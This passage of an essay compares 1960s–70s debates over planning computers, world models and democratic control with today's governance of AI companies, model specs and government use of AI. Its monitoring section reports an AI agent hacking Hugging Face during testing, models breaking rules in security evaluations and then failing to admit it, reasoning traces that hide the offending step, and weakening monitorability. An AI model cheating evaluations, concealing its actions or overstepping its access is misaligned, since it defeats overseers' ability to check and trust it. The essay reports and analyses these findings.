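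Gusewelle admired the warning but thought the programme had "an awful ring of lameness and inadequacy". He asked how many failed causes had already tried local groups and committees of prominent people. Isoardi and Polaino were harsher in *Erich Fromm* (1977), calling Fromm's hope an illusion without foundation. Fromm had already answered this kind of criticism in his preface, where he wrote that he was not optimistic, but that nobody should think in percentages while there was any real possibility of success.

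The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan raised a stranger objection in *Noble purpose, but to what end?* (1968), arguing that fitting means to ends was a nineteenth-century problem because instant electric information had made fixed goals impossible. This is hard to apply to a planning computer, which cannot look for the best plan until somebody has fixed a goal. Gusewelle's objection is much stronger. Fromm explained well why leaders might hide behind a computer, but the institutions he proposed would have given citizens few ways to expose such leaders.

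### Weizenbaum's case for refusing some uses

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed similar worries after writing ELIZA, a program from the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could one day treat patients. This shocked him, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued against giving computers certain kinds of work.

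One of Weizenbaum's arguments concerned large programs that a team writes over several years, adding a correction whenever something goes wrong. The first programmers leave, and their successors understand only the parts they work on. Eventually nobody understands the whole program, and the staff are afraid to change one part because they cannot predict how the change will affect the others. Samuel had attributed a machine's intentions to "the programmer", but in Weizenbaum's example no single person knows what all the lines do together, even though somebody wrote each one.

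He also discussed the secret American bombing of Cambodia, which began in 1969. Officials had the Pentagon's computers turn true reports of the raids into false ones, which misled people who thought they were seeing the secret record. Oversight failed because Congress could see only the system's output, not because the system was too complex to understand. Some people understood it well enough to falsify its results.

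Weizenbaum's other argument would apply even to a program that everybody understood. He thought wise judgement comes from living a human life, which a computer does not do, so nobody should give it tasks that require wisdom, such as the work of judges and psychiatrists. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had once asked him what judges know that people cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's answer was "nothing", but Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask the question.

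McCarthy replied with a review called "An Unreasonable Book". He found Weizenbaum's argument moralistic and incoherent, and warned that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse. The warning is his best point, because Weizenbaum did not say who should draw up the list of forbidden uses or how anyone could challenge it. But McCarthy's answer about judges does not address authority, because people could still want a judge they can question and remove even if a computer knew everything a judge knows.

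Weizenbaum's distinction is fairly easy to apply to planning. Solving thousands of equations takes no wisdom, but deciding how cold a pensioner's flat may become does. A parliament could leave the equations to the computer and make such decisions itself, but it would still need somebody to tell it when the equations contained one, as FIFI's treatment of wages did in France.

### Outsiders rerun the world models

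Outsiders managed to check one influential model in the early 1970s. The Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists, wanted to know how long the world economy could keep growing. Jay Forrester of MIT built a small model, World2, and printed its equations in *World Dynamics* (1971). Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens then used a larger model, World3, for *The Limits to Growth* (March 1972).

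These simulations had no objective function. They linked population, industry, food, pollution and resources such as metals and oil through feedback. More factories produce more goods, some of which are used to build new factories, and this uses up resources. As the best deposits run out, mining takes a larger share of the factories' output and leaves less to replace worn-out equipment. Industry eventually shrinks, along with food production and health services.

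In the standard run, resources would have lasted 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, but growth used them up much sooner and population fell before 2100. When the MIT group doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. Growth still ended before 2100 under their most optimistic assumptions, which also cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter from 1975 onward, doubled crop yields and added perfect birth control.

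The model reached politicians before its critics had time to examine it. In February 1972 Sicco Mansholt, a vice-president of the European Commission, cited the MIT work in a letter urging Europe to give less weight to material growth.

Robert Boyd, a student at the University of California, Davis, published one of the first tests in *Science* that August. He added technology to World2 as a variable and changed the equations to match what a technological optimist would expect. Population then levelled off at a high standard of living. This showed that Forrester's result depended on an assumption the optimists rejected, though it did not show that they were right. The Yale economist William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that *World Dynamics* had not tested its relationships against any data.

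The most thorough check came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex. Its book *Thinking about the Future* (1973), which American readers got as *Models of Doom*, included new runs by Sam Cole and Ray Curnow. They let technical progress continue year after year instead of happening once:

| | MIT's optimistic run | Sussex rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Use per unit of output falls to a quarter in 1975 and then stays there | Discovery and recycling increase the available supply by about 1 to 2 per cent a year |
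| Pollution | Falls to a quarter per unit of output in 1975 and then stays there | Control keeps improving at similar rates |
| Result | Growth ends before 2100 | Fast enough progress postpones the collapse indefinitely |

An improvement of 2 per cent a year reaches a factor of four after 70 years and about thirteen after 130, although the MIT assumption looks more generous at first. Continuing improvement can keep a resource from running out. If a country has enough of a metal for 250 years at today's rate of use, and use grows by 2 per cent a year, the metal will last about 90 years. If the amount needed per unit of output also falls by 3 per cent a year, total use shrinks slightly each year and the country never runs out.

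Meadows and her colleagues replied in the same book that the Sussex group assumed exponential progress had no limit, cost almost nothing and arrived without delay. They also saw no objective way to choose between the two groups' views of humanity's place in the world. Their objection about limits and costs was fair, since recycling plants cost money and cannot recover more metal than went into the products, but the MIT group had no better evidence that progress would stop after 1975.

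The Sussex group made mistakes too. They ran a model backwards from 1900, got an absurdly large population for about 1880, and took this as evidence against the model. But running such a model backwards magnifies tiny errors. If a discrepancy halves every year going forwards, it doubles every year going backwards, and after ten years it is about a thousand times larger. A parliament that relied on a single group of critics might have accepted the result of this test.

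Later data have not settled the dispute. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner found that thirty years of figures fitted the standard run fairly well. But the collapse in that run comes after those thirty years, so the fit is better evidence about the growth phase than about the collapse, which was the part people argued over.

To check the models, critics needed resources as well as the right to object. Boyd could work from printed equations. World3 was harder to check because its full technical report did not come out until 1974, and the Sussex group needed unpublished material from MIT. The group also needed computer time, programmers, and economists and other specialists to judge the assumptions. A university paid the group, so it did not depend on the Club of Rome's approval. The CGT had none of these advantages when it wanted to test wages in FIFI.

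Few members of parliament could have done this work, but they could have used its result. They could ask whether technical progress would continue at 2 per cent a year, and what it would cost, without following every equation in World3. A parliament with its own analysts could have ordered some runs that assumed this rate would continue and others that assumed it would not.

A group at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina, led by the geologist Amílcar Herrera, objected to the question the MIT model was built to answer. In *Catastrophe or New Society?* (1976), it argued that hunger and poverty were already a catastrophe for much of humanity, and that *The Limits to Growth* had taken the existing distribution of wealth for granted. The group's model started from basic needs for food, housing, education and health. It divided labour and capital among five sectors of the economy to maximise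 life expectancy at birth.

If the new policies began in 1980, Latin America could meet these needs by the early 1990s and Africa by about 2008. Asia would run short of farmland unless crop yields rose further than the model assumed. If income were not distributed more equally, countries would need several times as much output to meet the same needs.

No region adopted the programme, so its dates remain untested. They were optimistic, because the model assumed that governments would redistribute wealth and that people would cooperate. Its objective, life expectancy, was at least one that any voter could understand and dispute. But Herrera's group had chosen it, and no parliament had voted on it. Argentina's Congress could not have done so after March 1976, when the army seized power and dissolved the legislature.

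## Which arguments apply to advanced AI

Private companies own the most capable AI systems of late 2026, whereas ministries, planning offices and universities ran nearly all the planning computers of the 1960s and 1970s. A French deputy who distrusted the FIFI model could question the minister who relied on it. No minister answers to a parliament for OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude.

Today's systems can also act, whereas FIFI printed tables that affected French wages only when somebody made a decision. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, can run programs and log in to other computers. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions an OpenAI agent that, during testing, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parliaments had years to reconsider a steel mill, but people overseeing an agent may have seconds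 to reconsider what it is doing. Wiener's warning that criticism can come too late is therefore more serious for agents than it was for plans.

The aims of these models are also partly learned. A planning computer either had an objective function that anyone could print out or, like FIFI, had no goal at all. Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text and then reward the kinds of answer they want, but they do not choose what the model learns from those rewards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Arthur Samuel told Wiener that a machine puts out only what someone has put in. That is still true in the sense that people supply the data and the rewards, but it is little help in predicting what the model will do.

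### Who writes the goals

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its public Model Spec. The version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, software developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. When a user compares job offers, for example, the model may assume from earlier conversations that she wants predictable hours, provided it tells her so and lets her correct it. Frisch similarly drafted a minister's preferences before asking the minister about them.

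The five values have no weights, although they often conflict, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. In the economy of fuel and machines, a member of parliament could see that the computer counted a machine as 1.5 units of fuel, but nobody can look up how much harm a model will risk for a user's freedom. Researchers have to infer it from thousands of answers, some of which are mistakes.

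OpenAI argues that making a model more intelligent does not settle which trade-offs it should make between values, although intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. Paul Medow made the same argument about optimal plans in 1965. The argument also counts against Schelsky, who expected better knowledge to leave less and less to decide.

OpenAI's employees therefore make these decisions. Any of them can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Inside the company, this process is fairly close to Habermas's pragmatist model, because researchers, lawyers and product staff revise aims and methods together. Outsiders can read and criticize the text, but they have no vote on it.

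In the latest revision, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of the document to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he reports that an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, found no practical difference. The strict limits on serious harm remain, but side effects often fall on people other than the user, and nobody asked those people whether users should be able to waive the rule.

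For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI consulted roughly 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the mismatches concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

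An average of 80 per cent can hide large differences between people, as Cyberfolk's single reading would have done. If three quarters of the participants agreed with the Model Spec 95 per cent of the time and the rest only 35 per cent of the time, the average would be 80. OpenAI acknowledges that some disagreements reflect cultural divides, where no single default can satisfy everyone.

The experiment had the same weakness as Frisch's interviews, since OpenAI chose the prompts and admits that they shaped the feedback. OpenAI also skipped Frisch's last step, which was to take the final proposals back to the participants. Its internal reviewers adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest, and they were less likely to accept changes to higher-level rules. They had some good reason to be cautious, because people who judge one answer at a time may not consider what happens when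 a model gives millions of similar answers, for instance in targeted political persuasion.

Anthropic gave the public a larger role in its 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on one another's proposed rules for a chatbot, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version, and it showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social measures. The product people used changed much less. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

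### Governments that let AI draft and advise

Several governments have used AI to prepare decisions since 2025. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates set up an office to draft and revise laws with AI, which officials expected to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations. Britain tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It sorted the replies into themes, and officials who checked the work found nearly the same themes themselves.

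Albania went furthest in its language by calling an AI system a minister. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the system, Diella, as a minister who would make public contracts free of corruption. Parliament can question and remove a human minister, but Diella is software that a state agency built and runs. A deputy who suspects a rigged contract still has to find out which officials set the criteria and who can change the program.

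*AI to power change at the heart of government* announced a British taskforce led by Lord Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, and based in the office serving the prime minister and the cabinet. In the critical newsletter *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Oli Ritchie expected the government to keep extending AI through public services, including the writing of laws. The New Statesman (2026) reported that even optimists thought it reasonable to worry about handing power to models built in the United States and China. Someone who had worked at the highest level on the government's use of AI described a struggle between engineers, owners and politicians.

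In most of these cases a person still signs the decision, much as French deputies voted on the plan in 1964. The deputies complained that ministers had chosen the options and left them too little time. AI can help with the lack of time, because it could summarise 350 pages for a deputy in a minute. But it may narrow the options further, because a summary also leaves things out, and few deputies would ask for growth of 5.5 per cent if the summary didn't mention it.

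An AI adviser may also be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

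In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Volume seems to explain AI's advantage. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

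This is a problem for Habermas's hope that experts would explain their results in ordinary language. AI explains things very well, but a minister who finds an explanation convincing has learned little about whether it is true. Hackenburg and colleagues add that suppliers could gain power even if both sides had equal access to AI, because suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for. They also warn that a model with the wrong aims could influence the people who audit it.

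The results are weaker evidence about advice than about campaigning. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, whereas a planning office would presumably ask it for options. Participants were online volunteers who heard only one side, but members of parliament usually hear an opponent too. AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In response to these findings, a parliament could limit the length of AI briefings, get a second briefing from the opposition's adviser, and leave some time before the vote.

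### Monitoring AI agents

Developers now try to give Wiener's overseer the feedback he lacked by using monitors that review an agent's actions and written reasoning as it works. The monitor is typically another AI model, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call a system monitorable to the extent that somebody can catch it doing something undesirable. They conclude from the institute's tests of unreleased models that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

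The institute's tests also support Wiener's warning about literal goals. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five leading models in one set of tests broke the rules to reach the goal, and that when asked, models acknowledged this less than half the time.

The written reasoning does not always expose such cheating, because the model determines how much it writes. Some models wrote hardly anything about the step that broke the rules, according to Help Net Security. Soviet planners similarly depended on reports that factory directors wrote about their own factories.

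Weizenbaum's complaint about programs that no single person understands now has support from OpenAI, which writes that nobody can hold the full set of behaviours, the training process and its consequences in their head. It relies on many reviewers instead. Using many reviewers is sensible, but Weizenbaum's example was also a large team in which everybody understood a part.

Checking works much better when an answer comes with a way to test it. Planners can test a linear plan using its shadow prices, and mathematicians can check an AI's proof with a program that verifies each step. No such test exists for whether an agent will respect people's interests in a new situation. A second model can help, but Wiener wanted the checking machine to be independent, and two models trained on similar data, or by the same company, may make the same mistakes.

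The overseers also depend on the companies for information. At the end of November 2026 the institute wrote to the British prime minister about the growing use of AI to develop the next generation of AI. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable. Outsiders often cannot check the companies, and many of the letter's figures came from the companies' own assessments.

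Soviet ministries kept their data to themselves too, which is largely why Glushkov's network failed. AI companies have at least shared some data voluntarily, and competitors, journalists and former employees can contradict them in public, which Soviet statisticians could not do until the late 1980s. But a government that learns about a model months late can no longer decide whether the company should build it.

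### What AI-assisted deliberation has achieved

In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of a system they called the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the machine revised it.

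The 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views often moved closer together. The human mediators were not professionals, so this result is modest. The better result is that successful statements included the minority's objections, whereas in Etzioni's telephone scheme a minority of 40 per cent could disappear after the first round.

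The Habermas Machine does less than its name suggests. Habermas wanted people to answer one another's reasons in public, but participants could finish the exercise without speaking or writing to one another. At one stage, a model predicted their rankings, and its predictions in effect replaced their votes.

In early 2025, Warren County in Kentucky used AI for planning. It asked people in and around Bowling Green what they wanted over the next 25 years. Almost 8,000 residents submitted about 4,000 ideas and voted on them more than a million times, and Google's software sorted the results. At least 80 per cent of voters supported each of 2,370 ideas.

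That is far more people than Krauch's television programme could have handled. But they voted on each idea separately, so they never had to give up a park to get a clinic. The parliament that votes for 60 units of fuel and then for 60 units of machines makes the same mistake. Somebody in the county still has to cost the proposals, put together a few packages the county can afford, and let residents or their representatives choose among them.

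Taiwan came closer to connecting public deliberation with political power. In March 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, and about 450 of them met online in groups of ten to discuss fraudulent advertisements. AI helped to moderate and summarise the discussions. In July parliament passed a law that required online platforms to verify advertisers' identities and share liability for some losses. It is hard to tell how much the discussions contributed, because fraud was already an unpopular and urgent problem.

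Some campaigns want citizens to deliberate about AI itself. Context's *Britain's AI Summit* describes events around the 2023 summit, where Brenda Ogembo of DemocracyNext said that a citizens' assembly would need the information and infrastructure to explore several scenarios, as politicians do. French trade unionists made a similar request in 1970, when they asked for FIFI's operators to run the unions' variants.

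### Who claims authority over AI

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows how one company divides control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use that share. Four founders could presumably outvote all the public shareholders.

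A Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and bring expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly but can replace directors who refuse to do so. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have gone, which should make a takeover harder.

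Anthropic's trust resembles the council of respected citizens that Fromm proposed in 1968, except that Fromm's council could only publish its opinions. The trust is a real check on investors who might want to release a dangerous model for profit. But when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees were to choose their own successors. People affected by Claude have no vote on who the trustees are.

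| Who claims authority | Ground of the claim | Power they have |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Commitment to the company's mission | 50.1 per cent of votes on general shareholder matters |
| Anthropic's trust | Expertise and financial independence | Election of most directors |
| OpenAI's staff | Responsibility for the model | Approval of the Model Spec |
| AI Security Institute | Technical testing | Advice, and tests that depend on companies' cooperation |
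| Elected governments | Votes | Law, within their own territory |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published principles for AI legislation in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, they include risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. Companies could instead agree among themselves to limit how capable AI may become, and raise the limit only for those that can show adequate safeguards. But the companies would then decide which safeguards are adequate, and they have the most to gain from a lenient standard.

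In a statement reprinted in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". He proposed four international guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and public benefit. He hopes that the G20 group of large economies will sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reports that the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, had asked for a global compact a year earlier and said that humans must keep ultimate responsibility for decisions.

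President Donald Trump rejects international guardrails. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Trump and Burnham both hold power through elections, so "elected control" can mean control by a single leader or by a parliament that can overrule one. Burnham's plan gives the work to a cabinet committee that he will chair.

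"Human control" is even vaguer. It means only that a machine should not be in charge, but the dispute of the 1960s was about which humans should be. The small ruling group that Wiener feared would satisfy a rule that humans must always stay in control.

### Expert regulators and elected oversight

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, make perhaps the most detailed case for expert regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures know too little to write good technical rules and that companies cannot credibly regulate themselves. Under their proposal, a government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate for a given type of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government could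 withdraw the licence of any that failed.

This division of work is clever and leaves the goals with public authorities, but its obvious weakness is that a company would prefer a lenient regulator. Bond issuers pay the credit-rating agencies, which gave high ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Withdrawing a licence after an accident is a reasonable punishment when accidents are small and frequent, but not when nobody can repair the damage.

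The experts themselves acknowledge the limits of their knowledge. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the AI Security Institute as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that present safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems. The public could judge the Bundesbank by the inflation rate, but it has no comparable figure for judging whether AI is under control.

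Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, makes the fullest argument for elected oversight in *The Tech Coup* (2024). She argues that technology companies have taken over tasks that belong to public institutions without accepting the same duties to explain themselves. She also wants legislators to have independent technical advisers, much like the former Office of Technology Assessment in Washington. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) makes the simpler case that companies are openly trying to build systems that outperform people at most work, that voters will bear the risk, and that the developers do not know how to control such systems.

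Elected governments also have weaknesses here. The American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute gets about 10 million dollars a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. Parliaments are slow, and a law in one country does not bind a company in another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulators agree a new AI model would help develop medicines that save 50 lives a year, but would also carry a yearly risk of one in a thousand of an accident that kills 10,000 people. Such accidents would kill 10 people a year on average, so someone who counts only averages would release the model. Someone who thinks no company should gamble with 10,000 lives would refuse, and neither has made a mistake. Experts cannot settle that disagreement, so parliament should, as it should decide between fuel and machines. If experts cannot estimate the risk even roughly, which may be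 true now, parliament has to decide instead how much ignorance to accept and whether companies must wait for better tests.

### How far the comparison goes

Several present-day writers draw on the old debate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, quotes Wiener's warning about purposes in *Human Compatible* (2019). He concludes that people should stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that the machines have a reason to ask and to let someone switch them off. This proposal addresses the problem in Wiener's bottle factory example better than anything in the 1960s debate, but it does not specify whose wishes the machine should learn when tenants and machine builders disagree.

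The economist Dan Davies discusses Stafford Beer's ideas in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). He describes "accountability sinks", arrangements that send a decision through a rulebook or a computer so that nobody can be blamed for it. Wiener and Fromm had both noticed that leaders might hide behind a machine. Davies shows that leaders can also hide behind ordinary procedures, so taking the AI out of a ministry would not necessarily make anybody answerable.

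Goldfarb's doubts about applying Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model to socialism seem justified, because even if a chatbot can write down what a foreman knows, he has no new reason to tell the truth about his spare machines.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reject a different part of the comparison. They class large AI models with markets, bureaucracies and printing, which also organise knowledge that other people have produced, and argue that people should not think of the models mainly as intelligent agents. This makes Lange's description of the market as a computing device look more useful than Wiener's description of a learning opponent. Their view fits very well with a chatbot that summarises a consultation, but less well with an agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test,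 because market prices and library catalogues do not take actions like that.

Some similarities are only verbal, such as Diella's title of minister. The word "constitution" is a less obvious case. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a constitution with case law, and Anthropic calls its own document a constitution. The comparison fairly describes how general principles and particular rulings fit together. But a national constitution also limits the government that applies it, and courts can enforce those limits. OpenAI's staff can approve a new Model Spec whenever they like, and did so twice between August and October 2026.
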